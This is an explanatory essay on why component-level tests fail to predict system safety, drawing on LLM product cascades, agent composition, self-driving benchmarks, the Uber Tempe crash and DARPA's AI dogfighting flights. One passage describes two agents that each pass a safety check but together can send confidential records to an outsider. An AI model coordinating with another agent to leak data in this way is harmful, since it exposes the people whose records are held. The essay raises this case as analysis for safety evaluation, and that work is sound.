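Safety engineers describe safety as an emergent property of the whole system. Nancy Leveson is the best-known advocate of this view, which Paris and Rismani (2025) summarise in *When Openness Fails*. In older models, accidents were explained by a chain of broken parts or human errors. System safety instead examines how the parts interact, the constraints somebody has to enforce (such as a required braking distance), and feedback (such as a dashboard alert). An accident can happen even when every component works correctly, for example because the operators and engineers have different ideas of how the system behaves.

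Kroll and colleagues call a property emergent if it has a short description for the whole system but an awkward one for the parts. The requirement for a whole car can be "the car stops in time", but for the detector in the example above it becomes "never misses a pedestrian in five frames in a row", and that version holds only for a certain speed, tracker and set of brakes.

Their paper applies the idea to AI. They object to developers treating benchmarks for bias, toxicity or alignment as measures of safety, because risk depends on how and where people use a model. They support this with a series of disasters, including Chernobyl, where they say investigators found no specific component failure. Whether that example fits depends on what counts as a failure. The paper also mentions design flaws in the Soviet nuclear industry, and a part that follows a bad design still meets its specification.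 Because all the cases ended badly, they show that sound components can make an unsafe system, but not how often this happens.

In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) focus on products built on language models. They call the way components affect one another a *cascade*, and illustrate it with a hypothetical mental health chatbot for a company's employees. A user writes that they feel overwhelmed, and a database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the combined text as a crisis, the language model writes its reply accordingly, and the passing complaint ends up as a formal report to the employer.

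An audit of the language model alone would find nothing wrong in this case, because the model responded sensibly to its input. An audit of the finished chatbot might catch the bad outcome without identifying the step that caused it, especially since different companies may run the database, the classifier and the model. Neumann and Singh point out that components can also dampen or cancel each other's effects, so a cascade may improve the outcome. They offer a way to think about the problem but don't measure how common it is.

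Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, uses a nearly minimal example to prove that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose a forbidden result requires two capabilities at once. An agent with only one of them can't reach it, but two agents that each have a different one can reach it together. For instance, one agent can read confidential records but not send email, and the other can send email but not read the records. If they can exchange messages, the first can pass the records to the second, which can email them to an outsider.

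Spera, who works for an AI company and has a provisional patent on the method, acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. He found that 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks that used several software tools included a step that needed two or more capabilities together. The figure does not measure how often such steps are dangerous. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), audits of system safety are not common in AI.

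### When component scores do add up

Component quality still matters. Wu and colleagues note that a better model often improves the models that depend on it. When they gave their car detector the true distances instead of estimates, its score rose from 39.9 to 68.1. A large improvement in a component will usually help the system, but a small reduction in average error may not.

In some systems, a model's standalone score is close to the system's score. For example, when a model reads postcodes on letters, a misread letter goes to the wrong town, but the error has no effect on the next letter. If the model reads 99% of a representative sample correctly, about 99% of letters will go to the right town, provided the rest of the machine works.

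Multiplying success rates along a longer chain of components is sound if the tests count the failures that matter to the system, the test inputs resemble those each component will get in the system (including any that result from its own actions), and the failures are independent. Independence is much easier to do without than the other two conditions, because even when the parts' failures are related, the probability that at least one part fails is never more than the sum of their separate failure probabilities. Five parts that each fail 1% of the time therefore make a system that fails at most 5% of the time.

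For conventional software, *End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation* (2025) proves that separately verified modules remain safe together if they conform to *safety interfaces*, which formally specify what each module may assume about the others. Learned models are harder to verify this way because nobody can write an exact specification of every picture that contains a person. But engineers can still derive a requirement such as "no five misses in a row" from the system and test a person detector against it.

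### When a system is safer than its parts

Parts in series make a system less reliable, but backups make it more reliable. If either of two brake circuits can stop a car, and each independently fails 1% of the time, both will fail together about once in 10,000 times.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed how far this can go. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time. With 20 disks it takes just over a million moves, and a model that errs on 1% of moves would be expected to fail after about 100. The researchers asked for each move separately and sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p and there is one rival answer, the winner is right with probability

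pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p at 99% and k at 3, the vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 moves, so the chance of finishing without an error is roughly one in three. With k at 4, the vote goes wrong about once in 96 million moves, and that chance rises to about 99%. The system completed the whole puzzle without an error, using fairly small models.

The method works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step. If a model's most likely answer is wrong, extra votes make that answer more likely to win. A similar weakness spoiled the vote on Colombian law. Meyerson and colleagues also discarded answers with signs of trouble, such as bad formatting, because these signs tended to accompany shared errors.

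Errors also depend on how the components are connected. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents, with the same tools and computing budget for each. Errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results before combining them, and by a factor of 4.4 when a central agent checked the others' work. Letting agents read each other's work without such a check can make errors worse. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports that groups of agents filter out independent errors well, but when they keep reusing each other's text, they amplify an error until they all agree on something false.

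A safeguard can likewise make up for a poor component:

P(accident) = P(component fails) × P(safeguard fails, given that the component has failed)

Even detector A might be acceptable in a car with a separate radar that applies the brakes. If the radar misses only one in 100 of the pedestrians that A misses, it removes 99% of A's failures. If the backup instead uses the same camera as A and fog blinds both, it removes almost none. The benefit depends on how well the backup works in the cases where A fails, which its overall score doesn't measure.

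People can act as safeguards too. Kroll and colleagues cite research on organisations that stay safe with equipment they know is unreliable, because staff cross-check each other, maintain the equipment and investigate small irregularities. This is in slight tension with their statement that verifying components is a necessary step. Perhaps such an organisation needs to know how its components fail more than it needs components that seldom fail.

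Redundancy also creates new interactions. On Space Shuttle mission STS-124, a crack in a sensor circuit turned a diode into a capacitor, and each control module then interpreted the same sensors differently.

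## How well do standalone scores predict how a car drives?

In driving, researchers can compare the two directly by scoring software on recordings and then letting the same software drive in a simulator. They usually report how closely the two results match as a correlation. Ignoring the sign, a correlation of 1 means that the standalone score predicts the driving result perfectly, and 0 means that it doesn't predict it at all.

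### The same error, with and without crashes

For *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 neural networks to steer a car from camera images in CARLA, an open driving simulator. The networks differed in size, training data and training method. In the standalone test, each network predicted the steering angle for every image in a recording of an expert driver, and the researchers averaged the squared errors. In the driving test, each network attempted 25 trips through traffic, in a town and in weather that were not in its training data, while a separate program worked the pedals.

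Among the better half of the models, the correlation between steering error and the share of trips completed was 0.39, which leaves about 85% of the variation in driving success unexplained. Two models had the same squared error in the unfamiliar town (0.0066), but one completed 4% of its trips there and the other 56%. In another pair with similar errors, one model crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment, while the other completed most of its trips. A large error that lasts a second in a bend can cause a crash, but it hardly changes an average over hours of driving.

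Two changes to the standalone test helped. Adding recordings from cameras angled 30 degrees to the left and right raised the correlation to 0.77. Those images resemble what a car sees after it has turned off its line, so the test included some of the situations that a network's own mistakes would lead to. Counting how often the predicted angle was off by more than a tenth of the true angle gave a correlation of 0.64, even without the extra cameras. This measure also identified the best driver in 10 of 12 comparisons between versions, against 6 of 12 for squared error.

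A second group compared offline (open-loop) and online (closed-loop) tests as pass-or-fail checks, using 50 randomly generated scenarios described in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019). A steering network passed offline if its average error was below 2.5 degrees, and online if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. In a follow-up, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues reported that offline testing missed many of the safety violations that online testing found.

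A steady error can cause this, as with the planner that drifted to the left. A network that always steers two degrees too far left passes the offline test but soon leaves its lane. A network whose two-degree errors alternate quickly between left and right has the same average error but stays in its lane.

### The nuPlan competition

These steering networks were small and simple by today's standards. The nuPlan competition of 2023 tested more capable planners, using 1,300 hours of recorded city driving and a simulator built from it. *NuPlan* (2021) defines the competition's three tasks. In the open-loop task, the planner predicts what the human driver did next. In the two closed-loop tasks, it controls the car. The other vehicles repeat their recorded paths in one of these tasks and react to the car in the other.

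Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, ran a range of planners through all three tests in 15-second scenarios. The open-loop score depends on how closely the planned path for the next eight seconds matches the human driver's. The closed-loop scores depend on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. All three scores range from 0 to 100.

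| Planner | How it works | Open loop | Closed loop, recorded traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Small network; ignores all other road users | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM | Simple rule | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Improved rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |

Ranking the planners by open-loop score nearly reverses their ranking by how well they drive. IDM, the Intelligent Driver Model, is a rule more than twenty years old for following the centre of a lane at a safe distance from the car in front. It had the worst open-loop score but drove better than every learned planner. When the researchers tuned it for the open-loop test by cutting its maximum acceleration to a tenth, its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, but its driving score in reactive traffic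 fell from 77 to 54. All the planners received the exact position of every object, so poor perception can't explain the differences.

The competition ranked its 25 teams by the average of the three scores, so Dauner and colleagues had reason to raise PDM-Closed's open-loop score of 42. They added a network that adjusts only the part of the plan more than two seconds ahead. The simulator steers the car by the first two seconds of each plan, so the car drove exactly as before, but the open-loop score doubled to 84. An early version of this combination won the competition.

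Closed-loop scores have faults too. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a later paper on the nuPlan benchmark, also found that learned planners did best in the open loop and rule-based planners in the closed loop. But it warns that the reactive vehicles follow a rule much like IDM, which may favour IDM. This can't fully explain the result, because IDM did just as well among vehicles that repeated their recorded paths. Those vehicles are flawed in another way because, like the traffic in DriveE2E, they don't brake for the test car. Dauner and colleagues consider the recorded traffic too aggressive and the reactive traffic too passive.

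### Why carrying on as before scores well

One version of PDM-Open received only the car's current motion, with no map and no information about the road or anyone on it, and still scored 69 in the open loop. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives. A simple network given only the car's speed and acceleration matched the best planners of its day.

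Most recorded driving is uneventful. Suppose that in 97 of 100 clips the driver continues at 10 metres a second, and in the other three brakes for a pedestrian, covering 20 metres in three seconds instead of 30 metres. A planner that never brakes might be off by 0.5 metres in the 97 ordinary clips and by 10 metres in the other three, for an average error of 0.785 metres. A planner that brakes for all three pedestrians but is off by 0.8 metres in every clip has a worse average.

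A planner can also predict part of the recorded driver's behavior from the car's own motion. If the driver has already begun to brake, the car is slowing down, and the planner can predict more braking without detecting the pedestrian. In a closed loop, the planner itself produced the car's past motion, so a planner that just continues that motion will never start to brake.

The nuPlan results fit this explanation. When Dauner and colleagues gave the motion-only planner the previous two seconds of movement as well, its open-loop score rose from 69 to 72, but its score in reactive traffic fell from 51 to 38. PlanCNN, the learned planner that drove best, does not receive the car's own motion, and Dauner and colleagues suggest this may be why it drove best.

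### What the cheaper substitutes now predict

Full simulation is slow, so researchers have looked for better open-loop scores. The most prominent comes from a benchmark called NAVSIM. The planner proposes a four-second path from one recorded moment, and a program moves a simulated car along that path while the traffic repeats its recorded movements. The program then checks what would have happened instead of measuring the distance from the human's path:

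score = N × D × (5T + 2C + 5E) ÷ 12

N is zero if the car causes a serious collision, and D is zero if it leaves the road. T stands for keeping a safe time gap, C for comfort and E for progress. A safe, comfortable plan that makes half the possible progress scores 9.5/12, or 0.79.

Wang and colleagues at Bosch compared published NAVSIM scores with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in CARLA with traffic that reacts. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. Distance from the human's path again predicted driving scores poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.36 across seven planners, which could easily be chance. The planner with the smallest distance had the second-worst driving score. The NAVSIM score predicted driving scores much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners.

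This is real progress, but with only eight planners, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98, by a standard approximation. Most of the driving scores came from single runs, and the same planner's score can vary by about five points between runs.

A driving score also doesn't measure safety. A planner that hits a pedestrian but finishes the route gets 50, the same as one that hits nobody but stops permanently halfway. NAVSIM's collision component correlated with the driving score at only 0.45, compared with 0.83 for its progress component. One reason is that all eight planners had collision scores between 97.8 and 99.5, so there was little difference between them.

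SafeDrive scored best among the planners for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a time gap, but it came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because they also say that the scoring rules they used for this comparison report slow driving separately and relax the time limit.

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated Codevilla's experiment with 82 versions of a more modern planner on longer and harder CARLA routes, and found weaker correlations. The two error measures that had worked best with a single front camera in 2018, with correlations of about 0.65, now correlated with the driving score at 0.22 and 0.56. A measure that predicts driving well on one set of roads may therefore predict it poorly on another. The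 NAVSIM score also predicted driving less well in their tests than it had on nuPlan.

Their own measure gives more weight to errors where the model is uncertain. To calculate the weight, they run the model several times on the same image with random parts of the network switched off, and measure how much its predictions vary. The weighted error correlated with the driving score at 0.69, or 0.80 when they measured the variation across several separately trained models. They chose some of the measure's settings by optimisation, which may make it look better than it is. They also tested it on small physical vehicles. On longer outdoor routes with a radio-controlled car, the plain average error predicted the driving score better than the weighted error did.

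It is unclear whether open-loop scores work better within one family of models. Wang and colleagues cite research at Waymo, the robot-taxi company, in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way as the developers scaled up a single design. The relationship did not hold between designs. Open-loop scores would then be useful to a developer comparing successive versions of its own planner, but Aich and colleagues also tested variants of one basic design and found mostly weak correlations.

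Two surveys from 2026 reach similar practical conclusions. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* treats open-loop scores as supporting evidence only. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends reporting at least one score based on real recordings and one from a closed-loop test with reactive traffic. Closed-loop results also leave much room for improvement, as the best planner in Wang's collection completed 71% of Bench2Drive's routes without an offence.

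### Scoring a detector by the plans it changes

A detector doesn't produce a path, so none of these scores applies to it directly. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) proposed scoring a detector by how much its errors would change a planner's output. The calculation has four steps.

1. Train a planner on recorded drives. It receives a map and the true positions of all objects over the last two seconds. For each quarter-second of the next four seconds, it returns a probability for every 30-centimetre square that the car might occupy.
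2. Run this planner on a new scene with the true objects. Call the resulting probabilities P.
3. Run it again on the same scene with the objects that the detector reported. Call these probabilities Q.
4. Measure how far Q is from P, add this up over the time steps, and average over all scenes.

The distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

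D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

Suppose the car can only stop before a crossing or drive over it. Given the true objects, the planner gives stopping a probability of 0.9. If the detector misses a pedestrian on the crossing and that probability falls to 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If the detector instead misses a parked car far away and the probability becomes 0.88, the divergence is about 0.002. An ordinary detection score would count each error as one missed object.

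The researchers checked this by deleting five vehicles at a time from real scenes. The usual nuScenes detection score was nearly the same whichever vehicles they deleted, but their own score was worse when the deleted vehicles were close or fast. They also scored a leading detector of the time. In the scene with the worst score, the detector reported a non-existent vehicle directly in front of the car. In the scene with the best score, it reported several non-existent people, but the car was waiting at a traffic light and its plan didn't change.

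They then showed people 75 pairs of flawed detections on which the two scores disagreed, and asked which detection in each pair was more dangerous. In 79% of 730 answers, people agreed with the planner-based score. Some comments suggest that not everyone understood the task. The experiment also did not measure agreement with crashes in a closed loop, which would be stronger evidence than agreement with people's opinions.

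The score also depends on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which proposes a similar measure, warns that the same detections can score differently with another planner, so only scores from the same planner are comparable. This is inconvenient for a public leaderboard but useful to a manufacturer, which can test with its own car's planner. The test is still open-loop, so it can't measure whether the car recovers from an error.

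### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own experimental driving system, and one employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The woman was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the car was travelling at about 71 km/h when its radar first detected her.

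| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
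| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her more than five seconds before impact and the software kept reporting an object until the end, but it predicted her path wrongly. The software normally predicted where an object was going from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its type, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Each time it changed its classification of her, however, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It then had no record that she was moving steadily across the road, so it predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the lane beside the car.

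The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even the correct classification might not have been enough, because the designers had not programmed the software to treat crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the person's measured movement, and only while its classification of the person stayed the same.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and it detected an emergency. Uber had worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so the system was designed to wait one second before braking in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if its permitted maximum, 7 metres per second squared, could still prevent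 the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gently. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at about 63 km/h.

A rough calculation shows the effect of the rule. At 1.2 seconds, the car was about 22 metres from her and would have needed about 27 metres to stop under the maximum permitted braking. It could not have stopped in time, but if it had braked that hard at once, it would have reached her at about 28 km/h, ignoring the time brakes need to take effect. Braking might also have given her time to get clear.

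The Volvo had its own automatic braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. The car switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes were not able to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

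The operator was the only remaining safeguard, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. A camera in the car faced the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video.

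### Which test would have exposed each fault?

The table gives one assessment for each fault, with the benefit of hindsight.

| Fault | Could a standalone test have exposed it? |
|---|---|
| Classification kept changing | Yes. Run the detector on video of people pushing bicycles at night, and count the changes of label for each person. A test on separate photographs would record only wrong labels. |
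| Each change erased the track | Yes, if the tester feeds the tracker an object whose label changes halfway. With steady, correct labels it would pass. |
| No goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | Yes. Play back recordings of such crossings and compare the predicted paths with the real ones. |
| One-second delay and no hard braking to soften a crash | Only in part. The braking code would pass a test against its own specification. Showing the harm takes a simulated or real car and a pedestrian in its path. |
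| Factory braking switched off | No. The Volvo system worked, and the fault lay in combining it with Uber's. |
| Inattentive operator | No. Somebody has to observe operators during long, uneventful shifts. |

Either of the first two faults would have done little harm without the other. The tracker discarded an object's old positions when its label changed, and the detector's labels were unstable. An engineer testing the tracker alone would have had to know about the unstable labels to see the problem.

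The third fault was the easiest to foresee. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and the company had trained them for it on a closed course with motorised dummies. By then, the fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed, and to include crossing as a possible goal. It also removed the one-second delay, left Volvo's braking switched on, and went back to two operators. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, newer software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is good evidence that the changes fixed the faults behind this crash, but the developers knew in advance which case the software had to handle.

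### Using standalone scores to reject components

Three of the six faults would have shown up in cheap tests of single components, which is a good reason to run them. They are also much quicker. According to Wang and colleagues, one closed-loop evaluation in CARLA takes hours, while open-loop scoring is orders of magnitude faster and gives almost the same result every time.

Ul Haq and colleagues found that large prediction errors in offline tests always led to severe safety violations online, but a good offline result was only weak evidence that a car would drive safely. A developer with a hundred candidate steering networks could therefore use recordings to discard the worst and test only the rest in the simulator.

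Rejecting systems for low standalone scores works only if the test counts things that are wrong in any car. Rejecting every nuPlan planner with an open-loop score below 60 would have eliminated IDM and PDM-Closed, two of the best drivers, and kept Urban Driver, one of the worst. IDM and PDM-Closed scored low because they drove differently from the human, for instance by choosing another lane, which isn't a fault. Steering off the road is a fault whatever the human did, and so is failing to report a person ten metres ahead in daylight, unless another sensor reliably catches the same cases.

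## What changed when AI pilots moved from a simulated contest to a real aircraft?

Most of the driving research compares recordings with simulators, but a US military programme moved AI from a simulated contest into a real fighter jet. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, started the programme, called Air Combat Evolution (ACE), in 2019. It aims to get pilots to trust AI with dogfighting, or close-range air combat, so that they can concentrate on the wider battle.

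### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA prepared for ACE with a contest called the AlphaDogfight Trials. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials* how their employer, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), built the simulator and ran the events. The eight teams ranged from a four-person firm to large defence contractors, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). Each team wrote only an agent, the software that flies the plane, and APL supplied everything else.

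The plane was an F-16 in JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates how an aircraft moves. The test was closed-loop because an agent could adjust the throttle and control surfaces up to fifty times per simulated second.

At the first two events, in November 2019 and January 2020, the teams fought agents that APL had written. The final event ran from 18 to 20 August 2020. The teams fought APL's agents on the first day and one another on the second, and the top four went on to a knockout. Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin in the last round by 16 kills to 4. Its agent then won 5–0 against an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", who wore a virtual-reality headset.

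Neither side had to fire a gun. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built Lockheed Martin's agent, explain the scoring. A plane did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a cone, two degrees wide, in front of its nose:

damage per second = (3,000 − d) ÷ 2,500

Here d is the distance in feet, so the damage is 1 per second at 500 feet, half that at 1,750 feet, and zero at 3,000 feet. A fight lasted at most five minutes, and a plane that dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet lost. These rules rewarded aiming precisely and getting close.

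### What the simulator made easier

Each agent received its opponent's position, speed and orientation without sensor error. The cone extends only one degree to either side of the nose, so if a sensor misjudged the target's direction by slightly more than a degree, a perfectly aimed agent would miss. A delay could also cause a miss. If a target 1,500 feet away crosses at 500 feet per second, and its position arrives a tenth of a second late, it is already 50 feet, or nearly two degrees, from its reported position. An agent could learn to allow for such errors, but in this contest it didn't have to. The event's commentators praised the winner's "superhuman aiming ability", which depended on information that real sensors don't provide.

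Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a magazine report on the final, lists other differences. The pilot sat in a chair and felt none of the forces of hard turns, which may have helped him. The simulation also left out the safety rules for training flights, which require planes to stay 500 feet apart and forbid nearly head-on shots. DARPA's programme manager said that both sides broke these limits "routinely". Banger said that his training had made him uncomfortable with flying so close, and that the AI would exploit this. Leaving the rules out was defensible because they would not apply in a war, but a test flight with people on board needs them.

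The pilot had one advantage in that he could learn between fights and the agent could not. In the fifth fight he descended close to the 1,000-foot floor. Heron's earlier agents had dropped below it in almost half of their defensive situations, but the new one stayed above it and won. Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 instructor course 5–0, so the result did not depend on one design. But both agents had the same perfect information.

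Pope and colleagues found that running an unchanged network on a different computer could alter the result of a fight. They ran identical networks on identical inputs, but on a different type of graphics processor from the one used in training. The outputs differed by about one part in a million, probably because the processors round numbers differently. Over thousands of steps, these differences built up and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team fixed this by cutting the inputs to six decimal places and the outputs to two.

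APL's article acknowledges the contest's "unrealistic characteristics, such as perfect state information". The organisers wanted to find out whether AI could learn to dogfight, whether a contest would attract companies outside the usual defence contractors, and whether it would speed up development. DARPA also wanted to earn the respect of fighter pilots. The contest served those aims well, but none of them required proof that an agent could fly a real aircraft safely.

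### The first flights

DARPA planned to try the agents on small drones before a full-size jet, but skipped that stage because it could use the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 at the Air Force Test Pilot School in California. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) puts the time saved at a year or more.

AI first controlled the X-62A in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 test flights that month, shared between ACE and an Air Force programme for combat at longer range. Four developers supplied the ACE agents, including EpiSci and PhysicsAI, which had both taken part in the contest. The aircraft was now real, but its opponents and weapons were still simulated, and a safety pilot was on board to take over if necessary.

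The X-62A suits this work partly because engineers can program it to respond to its controls as another plane would, such as an ordinary F-16 or an MQ-20 drone. This lets them test drone software while a pilot is on board the X-62A. But it imitates only how a plane handles, so the drone's own sensors, computers and radio links would still need testing. The flights also help engineers trace errors. If an agent flies badly, the cause may be the agent or the simulated aircraft on which it trained, and the laboratory uses flight data to improve both.

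The X-62A can also take control away from the AI. The Air Current, an aviation news site, describes a system of "safety trips" that dates from the 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the plane nears one, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands it to the safety pilot. This is a form of runtime assurance, in which a simpler, trusted safeguard takes over from a component when the aircraft nears a safety limit. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said that every test was "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16.

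This let engineers swap one agent for another in minutes and fly a corrected version within hours. It also means the safety record reflects the AI, the safety trips and the pilot together. An agent that constantly approached the limits could still have an accident-free record in this aircraft, but might crash a drone without those safeguards.

### What differed in the air

DARPA reported no major problems in December 2022 but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", without giving details. Shield AI, one of the four developers, gives a more specific example in *Autonomy for the World*. Pilots found that the AI closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, and suggested limiting its closing speed according to its distance from the target. Engineers added this limit to the training, and the company says precision and safety improved at the next tests. It gives no figures and has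 an interest in presenting its product well.

Shield AI had used simulation scores to decide when an agent was ready to fly. An agent was expected to win more than 90% of fights when attacking and lose fewer than 10% when defending. But an agent can meet both targets while approaching its opponent in a way that a pilot finds hard to handle. The company also scored qualities such as smooth control and accurate shooting, yet it still took pilots to point out the problem.

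Flight results can also improve the simulator. The Aviationist (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin tested AI for evading missiles in a later X-62A project. Its engineers reproduced the AI's flight behaviour in simulation, tested corrections, and sent them to the aircraft within hours. If engineers keep correcting a simulated test this way, it should predict flight better than the 2020 contest could, at least for the manoeuvres they have flown.

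Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the ACE team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The software probably differed a good deal between the first and last flights, so an early result can't be assumed to hold for a later version. The line count doesn't measure how dangerous the original software was or how inaccurate the simulator was, because one wrong minus sign can crash a plane and a programmer can reorganise thousands of lines without affecting how it flies. Some of the changes may have added abilities or tried out ideas, and the X-62A allowed unusually quick software changes.

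### Mock fights with a real opponent

In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and finished with the planes flying nose to nose. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were a little over a second from collision. The safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI during these fights.

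Flying a real aircraft was an achievement and a much harder test than anything in the contest. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* quotes the Defense Department as saying that the team had trained and tested the agents to follow safety requirements, including collision avoidance and combat training rules. The contest had left out the combat training rules.

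The 21 flights are still a small sample. Even if no pilot had intervened on any of them, the true rate of intervention could be as high as 13% of flights, at the 95% confidence level. That calculation assumes the software stayed the same throughout, but it changed. The Air Force also did not say, in its statement about the switch, how often the automatic safety trips took over.

Officials would not release the AI's record of wins and losses, citing national security, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, had said in December 2023 that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test", but it is unclear whether he meant these flights. Without the results, outsiders can't check whether agents that did well in simulation also did well in the air, a comparison researchers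 have made for self-driving software. ACE's manager, Ryan Hefron, said that asking who won misses much of what the team tested. His point is fair if the main aim was to show that AI could fly such manoeuvres within the safety rules, but the public has no flight results to compare with the contest's 5–0 score.

The flights did not lead to a certificate. James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, said in 2024 that there was no route to certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

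### Replacing the perfect information

The move to a real aircraft at first kept the simulated contest's most helpful simplification. In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, Search (2025), an Air Force test pilot, explains that the AI in the X-62A did not use sensors to find its opponent. Instead, the other aircraft sent it the data it needed, which an enemy would be unlikely to share. Search adds that this data amounts to fewer than 100 numbers, whereas sensors may produce megabits of data per second, and someone has to decide how to turn that data into something the agent can use. Sensors can also fail. For example, an infrared camera can lose a plane that doesn't stand out against the sky.

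In April 2026, the X-62A made 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights, using live data from an onboard infrared sensor. The target was a T-38 jet (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). An intercept means manoeuvring into position against another aircraft, so these flights differed from the earlier dogfights in their task as well as in the added sensor. A parallel project tested rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their operators.

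| Test | Aircraft under AI control | Opponent or target | How the AI located it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Simulated F-16 | Simulated F-16 | Exact data from the simulator |
| December 2022 | X-62A | Simulated aircraft | Data from the simulation |
| September 2023 | X-62A | F-16 with a human pilot | Data sent by the opponent |
| April 2026 | X-62A | T-38 | Infrared sensor on the X-62A |

It therefore took more than five years after the contest's final for this line of work to test AI with a real aircraft, a real target and a live sensor together. Adding these a few at a time gives engineers a better chance of telling which one caused a new problem. But people who hear only that "the AI has flown a real jet" can't tell which parts of the system were still missing.

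### Standard F-16s

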